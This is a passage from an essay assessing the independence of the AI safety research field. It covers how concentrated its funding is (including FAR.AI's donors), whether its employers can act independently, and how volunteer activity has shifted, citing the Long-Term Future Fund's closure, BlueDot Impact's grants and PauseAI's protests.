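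The same check works for a single organization. The safety research nonprofit FAR.AI announced commitments of more than $30 million in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), with Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its supporters. Having several funders is better than relying on one, but these three all have donors who invested in Anthropic.

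Independent employers matter because researchers need somewhere to go when a company, university or government loses interest. About four-fifths of the staff McAleese listed worked outside the four big AI companies and the main government bodies, but many of their employers depend on the same few funders or belong to universities. A stricter count of independent employers would include only those that can hire without a host institution's permission and could survive losing their largest donor.

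Volunteer activity is the hardest sign to measure and the one that has changed most since 2005, when unpaid people did much of the field's work. A decline in volunteering can be hard to see when grants are available. The Long-Term Future Fund, which made 100 to 200 small grants a year until 2024, made only 20 in 2025 and announced in August 2026 that it was closing. BlueDot Impact, a training organization, has since made more than 1,200 small grants, so beginners can still get help, but most of them now expect it. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has said that its protests are small partly because people who understand the issue "tend to not like protesting". Protest attendance also jumps whenever AI is in the news, so a better measure would be how many people write, organize or turn up without pay in a month when AI is not in the news.
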